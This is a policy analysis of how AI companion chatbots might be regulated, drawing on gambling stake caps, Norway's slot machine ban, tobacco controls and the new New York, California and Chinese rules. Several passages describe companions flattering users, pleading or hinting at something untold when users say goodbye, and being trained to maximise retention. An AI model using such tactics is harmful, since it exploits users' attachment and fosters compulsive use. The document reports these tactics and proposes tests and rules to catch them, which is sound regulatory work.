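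A bigger difference is that companion users don't stake money. A gambler can lose a month's rent in an evening, and five of the nine questions in the gambling index are about money. A companion's user mostly loses time, sleep or the company of other people, and these losses are harder to add up and seldom happen all at once. But users can also lose something by quitting. Shen and colleagues quote the warning that Character.AI showed to users deleting their accounts, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose.

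Unlike a slot machine, a companion can also tailor its rewards to each user. Shen and colleagues think this is central to its appeal, because users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This is plausible, but the best experiment so far gives it only partial support. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory of past conversations had mostly null effects. Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions and was lower with the most intense ones, whereas a larger dose of a drug typically creates more dependence. However, the trial used a model much smaller than today's best, and a month may be too short for memory to matter. The lower attachment to the most intense versions is also little reassurance, since Kirk and colleagues place the typical 2025 model fairly close to the peak.

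Attachment to an AI companion has no real equivalent in smoking or playing slot machines. People grow attached to friends, miss them and rearrange their evenings for them, and nobody calls it a disorder. If regulators counted attachment as harm, they would be counting the main thing many users value about AI companions.

Sceptics add that people have raised the alarm about addiction to almost every new medium. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, a diagnosis that did not last. Critics whom Shen and colleagues cite say that research on chatbots has likewise shown too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired lives.

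The evidence is thin, as critics say, partly because of what researchers have measured. A four-week trial cannot detect a condition that doctors normally diagnose over 12 months, and most of the large studies measured feelings toward the chatbot and hardly covered lost jobs, failed courses or sleep. Video games are a better guide here than radio, because they show that a fear can be wrong about most users and right about a few. The fear that they would addict a whole generation was wrong, but the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder in the minority who lose control and suffer for it.

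"Compulsive use" is the safer term for a rule because it does not commit the regulator to a diagnosis that psychiatrists have not accepted. Nobody knows yet how many people it describes. Finding out would require surveying a random sample of users about any harm from their use, then repeating the survey a year later. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of users were affected, a survey of 1,000 would find about ten of them, and the true rate could be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 people, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

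## Writing limits on the design itself

Britain has limited the same type of gambling machine twice, mildly in 2015 and severely in 2019, with very different results. The machines are fixed-odds betting terminals, which bookmakers began installing in large numbers in 2001 and customers use mostly for simulated roulette. Until 2015 anyone could stake £100 on a spin every 20 seconds. *FOB-Ts in British betting shops* (Forrest and McHale, 2017) reports that the shops had nearly 35,000 terminals, which brought in more money than betting itself.

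### Stake, house edge and speed

A gambler's average loss per hour depends on three numbers:

expected hourly loss = stake × house edge × plays per hour

The house edge is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. On a roulette wheel with one zero, it is 1/37, or 2.7%. One spin every 20 seconds makes 180 an hour. The terminals also carried slot games, with a maximum stake of £2 but a spin every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour. The last row of the table is based on an assumed house edge of 7.5% for the slots.

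| Game | Stake | House edge | Plays per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette at the old maximum | £100 | 2.7% | 180 | £486 |
| Roulette at half the old maximum | £50 | 2.7% | 180 | £243 |
| Roulette at £2 | £2 | 2.7% | 180 | £9.72 |
| Slots on the same terminal | £2 | 7.5% | 1,440 | £216 |

A player who moves from £50 roulette to £2 slots cuts the stake by 96% but the expected loss by only 11%, because the slots are eight times faster and keep more of each stake. A rule that limits only stakes leaves the speed of play and the share kept up to the manufacturer and the player.

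Few people play at these maximums. Just before the 2015 rule, the average loss on the terminals was about 85p a minute, or £51 an hour.

### The soft cap at £50

From 6 April 2015, players who wanted to stake more than £50 had to use a verified account or get authorisation at the counter. The rule was meant to help people "stay in control of their gambling behaviour", according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015*. A study of loyalty-card holders suggested that most people who staked over £50 were problem gamblers, so the rule seemed well aimed.

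Forrest and McHale studied the manufacturers' weekly figures from February 2014 to October 2016. Bets above £50 fell sharply as soon as the rule began and were still 58% less frequent 18 months later. But players kept staking the same money in smaller bets. At the start, weekly stakes above £50 fell by £156 million, while stakes between £40 and £50 rose by £102 million. By October 2016, stakes above £50 were down £153 million, while stakes between £40 and £50 were up £147 million and those between £30 and £40 were up £12 million.

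Two £50 spins take twice as long as one £100 spin, so people played for longer. The average session on the terminals grew from 9.8 to 10.8 minutes, although part of that increase continued an earlier trend. Sessions of more than 45 minutes had been getting rarer, but their number jumped when the rule began and was still above the earlier trend at the end of the study.

Smaller bets could still have helped by making large losses less likely. Someone who puts £100 on red loses it 51% of the time, but someone who makes two £50 bets on red loses both only 26% of the time. That benefit disappears if players miss the excitement and switch to riskier bets, such as single numbers. Forrest and McHale could not see individual bets, only how sessions ended. Sessions with losses in the hundreds of pounds were 6% to 8% more common in October 2016 than just before the rule, but the earlier upward trend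 would have produced even more of them. The two researchers called the rule disappointing but did not think it had made things worse.

Most players treated £50 as a hard cap, although they could exceed it just by registering. Forrest and McHale suggest that many valued their anonymity.

### The hard cap at £2

On 1 April 2019, new regulations (*2018 No. 1402*, 2018) cut the maximum stake on these games from £100 to £2. They also revoked the £50 rule, which no longer had any purpose. Two days before the cut, the Gambling Commission wrote to bookmakers to remind them of their duty to protect customers (*Regulator warns gambling industry not to circumvent FOBT stake cut*, 2019).

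Losses on the terminals' high-stakes games fell steeply after the cap. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers worked on the surveys behind the change, puts the fall at 45%. The Christian Institute, a campaign group, cites official figures in *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically* that show losses of over £1.1 billion in the year before the cap and £624 million from October 2018 to September 2019. Half of that second period was before the cap. If players kept losing about £550 million every six months until the cap, they lost only about £75 million in the six months after it.

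Much of the money moved to other machines in the same betting shops. The blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), which is critical of the cap, reports that gamblers began spending £1.1 billion on them. Some of this was probably the fast £2 slot play in the last row of the table above. Even so, total spending on machines fell, which had not happened under the £50 rule. The blog also reports signs that some spending moved online, and that a quarter of Britain's betting shops closed.

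It is much harder to tell whether fewer people came to harm. The University of Birmingham credits the cap with reducing harm, but money lost is only a rough guide to harm. A later survey of 4,018 people found 11 problem gamblers, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.14% to 0.49%, and a halving or doubling could easily have gone unnoticed. The Gambling Commission points out that the pandemic then closed the premises, which makes later figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

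The two British limits differed greatly in size as well as in whether they were compulsory, so comparing them doesn't show that hard caps work and soft caps fail. A player used to staking £100 at once needed two spins under the £50 rule, but 50 spins and nearly 17 minutes under the £2 cap. The inconvenience of the £2 cap probably mattered at least as much as its being compulsory.

Some experimental evidence supports stake limits. Harris and Griffiths report that in the Australian venue trial by Sharpe and colleagues, people on machines with a $1 maximum bet played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money, while slower reels made little difference. However, *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* found that players place more bets in games with a lower maximum bet. That study compared existing games, so its result may partly reflect which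 players choose games with low limits.

Good studies of compulsory design limits are rare. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of the field, found only two on restricting machine features, both by Hansen and Rossow. They found that teenagers gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems after Norway removed banknote slots from its gambling machines. The change was largest among the heaviest users, as a regulator should hope. The proportion playing at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion playing at least 20 times.

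### Online slots, from spin speed to stakes

Britain regulated the speed of online slots before their stakes. Since October 2021, each spin must last at least 2.5 seconds, and games may not offer auto-play or features that speed up play. The rules also ban games from presenting losses as wins.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes*, from June 2023, found less intense play and no rise in stakes to offset the slower spins. Fewer players said they had several games open at once, and there was no sizeable move to other products. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, according to the law firm Wiggin. The results are encouraging, but the regulator was judging its own rules and had no unregulated comparison group. It also could not measure any effect on problem gambling, because the national health survey had changed its method. Since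 the new rules all started together, nobody can separate their effects.

Online slot stakes remained unlimited until 2025. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023) had reported that 1% of accounts produced over 40% of what operators earned from slots. It also showed the weakness of a stake limit, since people can lose a great deal through many small bets, and 87% of the bets from accounts flagged as high-risk were already below £2.

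The maximum became £5 a spin on 9 April 2025, and £2 for adults aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. At £5, 1,440 spins an hour and a house edge of 5%, the expected loss is still £360 an hour. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026, the fourth quarter under the limits, with the same months a year earlier:

| Online slots | Change over the year | Level in early 2026 |
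|---|---|---|
| Money kept by operators | +12% | £773 million |
| Number of spins | +7% | 25.1 billion |
| Active accounts (monthly average) | +6% | 4.8 million |
| Money kept per session | −5% | £3.82 |
| Sessions over an hour | −12% | 8.9 million |

The first two rows imply that the average spin cost players about 3.1p, up from about 2.9p before the limits. Sessions became shorter and cheaper, but part of that fall could be because some operators had changed how they define a session. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) shows much the same pattern in the quarter before, with income up 10% and long sessions down 16%. Over the whole financial year, online casino income rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion, according to Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026).

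This does not prove that the limits failed. Online slots had been growing for a decade and might have grown faster without them. The government's test of success was a lower average session loss among players at risk, which cannot be measured from figures for all players. The Gambling Commission expects some first findings from an independent evaluation by the end of 2026.

From June 2027, new British gaming machines in the category that includes betting-shop terminals must have time and loss limits, show the player's net position and leave out turbo features, which speed up play. Tupikova (2026) notes in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* that existing machines are exempt. That exemption has some justification because replacing a physical machine costs money. A company can change an AI companion for all its users with one update, so a similar exemption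 for existing companions would be hard to defend.

### Limits on nicotine and flavour

Limiting the nicotine in the tobacco itself leaves less for smokers to extract. This avoids the mistake of the "light" cigarette, which relied on a ventilated filter that smokers can compensate for.

In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (2015), Donny and colleagues gave 840 smokers free cigarettes for six weeks, with nicotine ranging from 15.8 mg per gram of tobacco, about the usual strength, down to 0.4 mg. By the end, people with the weakest cigarettes smoked 14.9 a day, with no significant sign of puffing harder to compensate, while those with the usual strength smoked 21.3. A cut to 5.2 mg made little difference, so a modest limit would probably have failed. Many participants also smoked ordinary cigarettes, which the trial could not prevent and a national rule would make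 harder.

Hatsukami and colleagues (2018) followed 1,250 smokers for 20 weeks and compared an immediate cut in the nicotine content of cigarettes with a gradual one. The immediate cut reduced smokers' exposure to toxic chemicals more, but more smokers in that group dropped out.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting nicotine in cigarettes to 0.7 mg per gram of tobacco. The rule was still a proposal when public comments closed that September. New Zealand passed a similar limit in 2022 but repealed it in 2024, before it took effect. The evidence for the policy therefore comes from trials run while ordinary cigarettes were still on sale.

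Flavour bans have a longer record. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol. *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko, 2017) linked the ban to a 17% fall in the chance that a teenager smoked cigarettes. The ban also coincided with a 34% rise in cigar use and a 55% rise in pipe use. Flavoured cigars and pipe tobacco had remained legal.

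Canada's 2017 national ban on menthol cigarettes clearly did some good, but most menthol smokers went on smoking. Chung-Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of menthol cigarette bans on cessation and smoking behaviours in Canada*, followed people who had smoked menthols before the ban. About 22% had quit, compared with 14% of other smokers. Another 59% had switched to ordinary cigarettes, and nearly 20% still smoked menthols, which they mostly bought on First Nations reserves.

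The FDA withdrew its proposed menthol ban in January 2025, but California had banned menthol cigarettes in late 2022. R.J. Reynolds responded to California's ban with "non-menthol" cigarettes containing a synthetic cooling agent. When a rule bans a specific ingredient, companies can switch to a substitute with the same effect. If a rule banned a specific phrase for AI companions, companies could likewise switch to different wording with the same effect.

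### Three sets of rules for companions

New York, California and China have all written design limits for companions, and all three mention something like flattery. New York's is a State Senate bill, *S. 9051--B* (2026), which was introduced in January 2026 and would take effect on 1 January 2027. California has already enacted Adam's Law, whose design rules apply from 1 July 2027. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic interaction services" on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, as Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains.

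| | New York bill | California's Adam's Law | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Everyone, until the operator has established that they are an adult | Users under 18 | Users of any age, with extra rules for minors |
| Flattery | Any flattery or sycophancy | Praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" | "Excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence |
| Keeping people talking | Emotional appeals, and engagement put ahead of safety | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Inducing dependence or addiction, or damaging real relationships |
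| Memory | No use of personal matters from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Off by default, but a parent can switch it on | General privacy safeguards |
| Duty on the company | Do not provide the feature | Take reasonable measures to prevent the conduct | Do not design or run the service this way |

The New York bill lists twelve banned features. Besides those in the table, they include claiming to be human or to feel emotions, claiming a personal relationship with the user, asking about the user's feelings unprompted, and encouraging the user to keep conversations secret. Several others concern dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm.

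Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of conduct, many of them the same. It adds simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the companion for emotional support, and claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, the company must assess the risks to children and describe how it tested for them.

The wording of the duty matters because even a well-designed chatbot will occasionally flatter someone. If a companion did so in one reply out of a thousand and sent New York minors a million replies a day, it would break the New York rule 1,000 times a day. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so a court that counted each flattering reply as a violation could in theory impose $25 million for a single day. California's "reasonable measures" standard allows for some failures but doesn't specify how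 many. A test with a stated threshold could settle that.

China's Article 8 prohibits inducing dependence rather than listing banned tactics. It covers adults, who are not the main focus of either American text, and a company cannot escape it by inventing a new tactic. But companies have to guess what counts as inducing dependence, and the largest ones were cautious. Doubao and Qwen, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, announced in early July that they would shut down the characters users had built. Some users had about ten days before losing a companion they had had for two years, or one modelled on a dead relative.

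ByteDance, which runs Doubao, directed those users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, and many smaller apps carried on as before. The rule has therefore caused substitution within a single company, as one would expect from the gambling and tobacco records. It is too early to know whether anyone became less dependent. None of the eight headings in the required safety assessment is emotional dependence.

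Lawmakers can write narrower limits. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 prohibit specific tactics aimed at minors, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment.

### Whether the definitions catch tutoring tools

New York's bill covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The Business Council, the state's business lobby, objects in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this definition would include homework helpers, language-learning apps and coding assistants. A tutor that said "I think you did a great job on that answer" might be offering a personal opinion, which the bill prohibits.

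The Business Council was attacking an earlier draft. The later text drops the ban on first-person pronouns and the provision for private lawsuits that the Council complained about, but its point about tutors still applies. The bill exempts research and technical assistance only if the system cannot respond on other topics, and a tutor built on a general language model usually can. Under the twelve-hour rule, such a tutor could not use what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia.

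Exempting everything sold as educational would be a poor solution, because a companion could then be marketed as a study partner. A drafter could instead keep the broad definition and narrow the prohibited conduct. The memory rule is a good candidate. Memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so the case for a blanket ban is weak, and a ban would obviously make a tutor less useful. A better rule might let a system use old information to help with a task the user has asked for, but not to persuade the user to stay, return or spend.

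Limits on flattery need similar care, because praising a good answer is part of teaching. California's reference to context allows for such praise, but New York's bill does not.

### Turning "discouraging breaks" into a test

A regulator can enforce a limit on "discouraging the child from taking breaks" once it specifies how to detect this behavior and how much of it is too much. The figures below are illustrative.

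| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | After the user says they are leaving, the reply gives a reason to stay, asks a new question, acts hurt or hints at something still untold |
| Prompts | 500 goodbyes that vary in wording, mood, character and length of the preceding chat |
| Runs | Two for each prompt, from a child's account, giving 1,000 replies |
| Rating | Two people who do not know which company made the product, with a third to settle disagreements |
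| Threshold | At most 2% of replies may discourage leaving; the product fails if 29 or more of the 1,000 do |
| Exception | The user mentions self-harm, in which case a crisis referral is the right reply |

The rule's description of the behaviour has to include hints that the companion has more to say, such as "one more thing". A rule against emotional appeals would not cover these hints, which were the most effective tactic in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

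The cut-off is 29 instead of 21 to allow for chance. A companion whose true rate is 2% will produce 29 or more bad replies in about 3% of tests, so the regulator will seldom fail a product that complies. A companion whose true rate is 4% will produce 28 or fewer, and so pass, in about 3% of tests. A test of only 100 replies would distinguish the two much less reliably. All five apps that De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative had rates above 13%, so they would almost certainly fail.

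These error rates assume that each reply is independent, but two replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so 500 prompts with two runs each are better than 50 prompts with 20 runs each. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.1, the first design is equivalent to about 909 independent replies and the second to only about 345.

Raters also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of the bad replies and wrongly flag 1% of the good ones, a companion with a true rate of bad replies of 2% would appear to have a rate of 2.8% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01). It would then fail more than 40% of the time. The regulator should measure the raters' accuracy on replies with agreed labels and adjust the cut-off, especially if a language model does the rating.

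### Testing for excessive flattery

Judging whether praise is "excessive" requires a comparison, which a count of compliments doesn't provide. One approach is to submit 200 pieces of schoolwork of varying quality twice each, once as the user's own work and once as a classmate's. Raters who see only the reply score its praise from 1 to 5. Since the work is identical, any difference in scores comes from the companion's tendency to flatter the user.

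Suppose the average is 4.3 for the user's own work and 3.4 for the classmate's, a gap of 0.9. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 across pieces, the margin of error for the average gap is 1.96 × 1.2 / √200, or about 0.17. The true gap is probably between 0.73 and 1.07.

The threshold should be based on how much teachers soften their judgement when they speak to a child about the child's own work. If 20 teachers given the same task showed a gap of 0.3, a limit of 0.5 would let companions be somewhat gentler than the teachers. The test would still miss a companion that overpraised everybody equally, so raters should also compare its scores for the weakest work with the teachers' scores. Testing for flattery about a user's conduct toward other people requires separate prompts, and Cheng and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure this flattery against human answers.

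### Rules on outputs and rules on the training objective

A rule on outputs applies to what the companion writes. Outsiders can test compliance without access to the company, and the rule covers clingy behavior whether the company rewarded it or the chatbot learned it from novels. But someone has to anticipate each tactic. The rule can also miss manipulation aimed at a few susceptible users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and in the United States it could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

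A rule on the training objective restricts what the company rewards. It might read: "An operator may not train a companion, select its replies or choose between its versions based on how long users talk, how often they return, or any prediction of either." This would have prohibited Chai's reward models regardless of the tactics they produced. It would also cover tactics nobody has invented yet, much as a limit on nicotine in tobacco applies regardless of how people smoke it.

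The New York bill tries something similar by banning outputs that "optimize user engagement" at the expense of safety guardrails. The Business Council calls this provision vague and circular. The objection has some merit, because nobody can tell from a single reply what the company optimised. The ban should apply to training instead, and whoever enforces it should have access to the company's records.

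Even then, a company can use a substitute measure. Meta's researchers rewarded predicted heart emojis partly because hearts went along with retention, and the sample rule above would not clearly cover that. A drafter could extend the rule to any signal the company chose because it predicts time spent or return visits, but it is difficult to prove why an engineer chose a signal such as thumbs-up ratings, which also reflect good answers. Banning companies from looking at retention altogether would go too far, since a sudden drop can show that an update has made the product worse. The rule could let companies monitor retention for faults but forbid them to prefer a version because its retention was higher.

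Rules on what a company rewards in training and tests of its product's outputs can each catch problems the other misses. A company that trains only on approval may still produce a chatbot that flatters users, which an output test can detect. But a product can pass every output test while its company rewards return visits, because training may find tactics the tests don't include. Failing an output test could give the regulator the right to demand the company's reward definitions and launch records. Companies whose products pass would then face fewer demands for confidential documents.

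## Limiting time, spending and availability

Design limits still let people use a product for as long as they like. Regulators can also restrict use directly by limiting hours or spending, or by making the product harder to access. Norway has applied such restrictions to gambling more thoroughly than almost any other country. It removed its slot machines in 2007, then brought back a smaller number with compulsory loss limits.

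### Norway's slot machine ban

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, in places such as grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. Over 100 private companies ran them, and by 2005 they brought in 45% of the country's gambling revenue. As more people sought treatment for gambling problems, the government decided to give the state company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on the machines. The private operators fought this in court and lost. The change came in three steps:

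- From July 2006, the machines could not accept banknotes.
- At the end of June 2007, the operators had to remove them.
- From 2009, Norsk Tipping installed new machines, about a fifth as many. Players need a personal card, through which a central server enforces a maximum loss.

Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, combined 14 years of telephone surveys, with 28,251 respondents, to estimate how many people had gambled in the past year:

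| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

After the ban, participation in slot machines fell by 17.2 percentage points, while participation on foreign sites and in bingo halls, which still had similar games, rose by only 0.6 points each. These figures count a person who bets once a year the same as one who bets every night, so they would barely change if a few heavy players moved a lot of money to those alternatives.

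Revenue is a better measure of how much money moved. The machines took in about NOK 5.3 billion in 2005. By 2008, when they were gone and few replacements had been installed, total gambling revenue had fallen by NOK 3.8 billion, so revenue from other gambling had grown by about NOK 1.5 billion. Even if all of that growth was substitution, more than 70% of the machines' revenue did not move to other recorded gambling. Calls to the national helpline fell from 2,100 to 657 over the same period.

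Two studies of slot machine players reached different conclusions about how Norway's ban on the machines affected those most at risk. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) surveyed 1,293 former machine players before and after the ban. Afterward they gambled less and had fewer problems, and even the most active players cut down. They also spent less time on other kinds of gambling, perhaps because playing the machines had led them to it. But the research institute SINTEF, in *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, found no significant change in gambling among people with a gambling problem. SINTEF also interviewed 48 gamblers. About half of the slot machine users among them had cut down sharply or stopped, and the other half gambled as much as before or more, but with so few interviews this split is a rough guide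 at best.

Removing only some of the machines seems to achieve much less. South Australia removed 2,168, and *Using the Synthetic Control Method to Evaluate the Impact* describes a survey of 400 people in which only 7.5% had changed how they gambled. Gambling revenue rose, according to *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*. Closing one companion app while dozens remain would be closer to South Australia's policy than to Norway's.

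### The later fall in problem gambling

The number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in 2022, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* (2023). The slot machine ban can hardly explain a fall that began more than a decade later. The share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk on the Problem Gambling Severity Index had dropped from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.0% in 2013, but rose to 4.5% by 2019 as online gambling grew.

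Pallesen, Mentzoni and colleagues (2023) offer several explanations in *Omfang av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2022*, the survey behind the 2022 figure. Norsk Tipping cut the most a player could lose at its online casino from NOK 10,000 a month to 5,000, in two steps in 2020 and 2021. Banks became stricter about blocking payments to foreign gambling companies, and people saw less gambling advertising. A national debt register, set up in 2019, made it harder to borrow money to gamble. Pandemic closures may also have changed some people's habits for good. The gambling regulator credited the measures against foreign companies, but so many things changed in three years that nobody can work out how much each one contributed.

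The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to about 130 problem gamblers among respondents in 2019 and about 44 in 2022, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the response rate dropped from 32.7% to 26.0%, and people with serious gambling problems may have become less willing to answer. The same research group also followed 4,956 people who took part in both years and found no change in how many had gambling problems (Pallesen, Syvertsen and colleagues, 2023, *Endring av penge- og dataspillproblemer i Norge 2019-2022*). That is weak evidence against a fall, because many of those with problems in 2019 did not answer the second time. Some improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

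Norway's loss limits do not apply to foreign gambling companies. First-time calls to the gambling helpline rose by 44% in 2025, to 562, according to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report from the gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet. Online casinos were the main problem in 422 of these calls. Of those 422, 273 concerned only foreign companies and 15 concerned only Norsk Tipping.

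### Compulsory and voluntary limits

Few gamblers set limits when they have a choice. The Australian state of Victoria introduced YourPlay, a card that let slot machine players set limits on their time and losses. Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of YourPlay*, had expected the cards to account for 1% to 5% of turnover in hotels and clubs, but the actual share was 0.01%. The scheme cost about A$57 million over five years. One venue manager said it had been implemented successfully but had failed.

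The venues were a large part of the problem. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up on 157 visits and failed on 119. Staff gave them no card 58 times, only a loyalty card 30 times and a card that didn't work 31 times. On ten visits, staff discouraged them from joining. A venue loses money when its customers stick to their limits, and so does a companion company that profits from long conversations. If such a company has to offer a voluntary limit, a regulator should send testers to try setting one.

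Online schemes do better, but most customers still don't use them. *Setting limits on expectations* (Heirene and Wohl, 2025) reports that 1% to 17% of players use voluntary tools, based on company records. Surveys give higher figures, probably because people who use such tools are also more willing to answer questions about them. Gambling Research Australia (2022), for example, found that 32% to 41% of regular bettors used deposit limits. Messages encouraging customers to set a limit make little difference. In an experiment described in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, they raised the share who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%.

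People who set limits tend to gamble less afterwards, but they may have already decided to cut down. Reviewers disagree about whether limits can backfire. *Prevention and Harm Reduction Interventions for Adult Gambling at the Local Level* repeats a warning that problem gamblers set higher limits and then exceed them. *‘Playing to extinction’* checked the references behind a similar claim and found they did not support it.

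A compulsory limit can be a fixed cap or an amount the player chooses. Norway sets a maximum loss that no player can raise. At the Crown casino in Melbourne, machine players have had to set limits on their time and losses since December 2023, but they choose the amounts, so a player can comply by setting a very high limit that gives no protection. Crown lost about 13% of its visitors after the change, according to The Nightly's *Crown Resorts trims annual loss to $165m amid ‘challenging conditions’*. Those visitors may not have gambled less, since they could still play without a limit in the state's pubs and clubs.

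Some gamblers get around even compulsory limits. VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025) reports that 22 customers at Crown kept playing after reaching their limit, and another 10 used a card that was not in their legal name. Norsk Rikstoto, which runs Norway's horse betting, lets customers add their winnings from the past year to their loss limit. Lotteritilsynet reports that 97% of the company's high-risk customers had switched this option on. The people a limit is meant for have the most reason to look for exceptions, so drafters should assume they will find them all.

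Some players respond to compulsory limits by gambling elsewhere, but this is not a decisive argument against the limits. In the Norwegian surveys that Heirene and Wohl cite, only 16% to 18% of higher-risk players said they turned to other betting companies after reaching their limit.

### Self-exclusion

Self-exclusion lets a person ask a company to refuse them service. It suits people who know they have a problem but don't trust themselves to stay away. In November 2025, after the regulator complained, Norsk Tipping made its exclusion button easier to find. Exclusions from all games then tripled, and exclusions from its online casino rose by 350%. Few people reversed their decision. Only the button's position had changed, so many of these customers had presumably wanted to exclude themselves before but had not found out how.

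The self-exclusion button also has to work. For four months in 2024, people using Norsk Tipping's iPhone and iPad app could not exclude themselves from gambling. The regulator fined the company NOK 36 million.

A companion could have the same button. The user would choose a period, such as a month, during which the company would block the chat and send no notifications. The request should take effect without a conversation, because the companion could otherwise plead with the user to stay. The company should also keep the user's chat history until the period ends. Otherwise someone who wants only a month away would risk losing the companion for good, and might not press the button.

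### Taxes and smoke-free places

Tax is among the best-supported measures against smoking. In *Effectiveness of Tax and Price Policies for Tobacco Control* (2011), the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that a 10% rise in cigarette prices cuts consumption by about 4% in rich countries (a price elasticity of around −0.4). Roughly half of the reduction comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from people who smoke less.

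Suppose a pack costs $8, of which $3 is tax, and smokers buy 100 million packs a year. The government adds $2 of tax, and the price rises to $10. New sales are

100 million × (10 / 8)^(−0.4) ≈ 91.5 million packs.

Smoking falls by 8.5% and tax revenue rises from $300 million to about $457 million, without any smoker having to install anything or admit to having a problem.

This tax has no obvious counterpart for a free chatbot, because there is no price to tax. A regulator could tax something else, but each option has drawbacks.

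The company could pay a levy of 10 cents for every hour of conversation. If it passed the cost on, a contented user who talks for three hours every evening would pay $9 a month, while a compulsive user who talks for forty minutes a night would pay $2.

**A tax on advertising** would reduce the company's gain from longer conversations without charging the user. If a minute of chat earns 1 cent from adverts and costs 0.6 cents in computing, the company gains 0.4 cents from each extra minute. A 30% tax on the advertising income would cut that gain to 0.1 cents, and any tax above 40% would turn it into a loss. But if computing costs fell to 0.1 cents a minute, the tax would have to exceed 90% to cause a loss. The tax would also not affect companies that rely on subscriptions.

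A monthly cap on spending for virtual gifts and extra messages would work much like Norway's limit on gambling losses. Where users pay through an app store, the store could apply one cap across several companions. A spending cap seems the most practical of the three limits, though it would not affect people who use a companion for free.

Smoke-free rules restrict where people smoke. *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) reviewed 26 studies and linked completely smoke-free workplaces to a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the share of workers who smoked. Workers who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Most of the studies did not assign workplaces at random, so some of the difference may be due to the kinds of workplace that went smoke-free.

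The main justification for restricting where people can smoke was that smoke harms others in the room, which an AI companion doesn't. But a school could block companions during lessons, and parents could block them at night. A block between midnight and six would help people who lose sleep to a companion. It would also cut off people who are awake and in distress then, so it should leave crisis help available.

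### China's limits on gaming hours

China's limits on video games are the closest test of a time cap on a digital product. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for at most 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined over 7 billion hours of play from before and after the rule, in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. Heavy play did not fall. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play after the rule as before, an increase too small to matter in practice.

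The researchers could not tell children's accounts from adults', so the much larger number of adults might have hidden a fall among children. Their data also covered only part of the industry, where enforcement may have been weaker than at the largest companies.

In 2021 China's government cut minors' online gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. But Tencent could count only the players it had identified as minors, so a boy playing on his grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. Strict identity checks did not close this gap. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* notes that minors can still register for companion apps with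 an adult's ID or phone number.

### California's daily limit for children

From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit children to one hour per continuous session with a companion and two hours a day in total. Only a parent can change these limits. If no parent has linked an account, the company must leave them in place.

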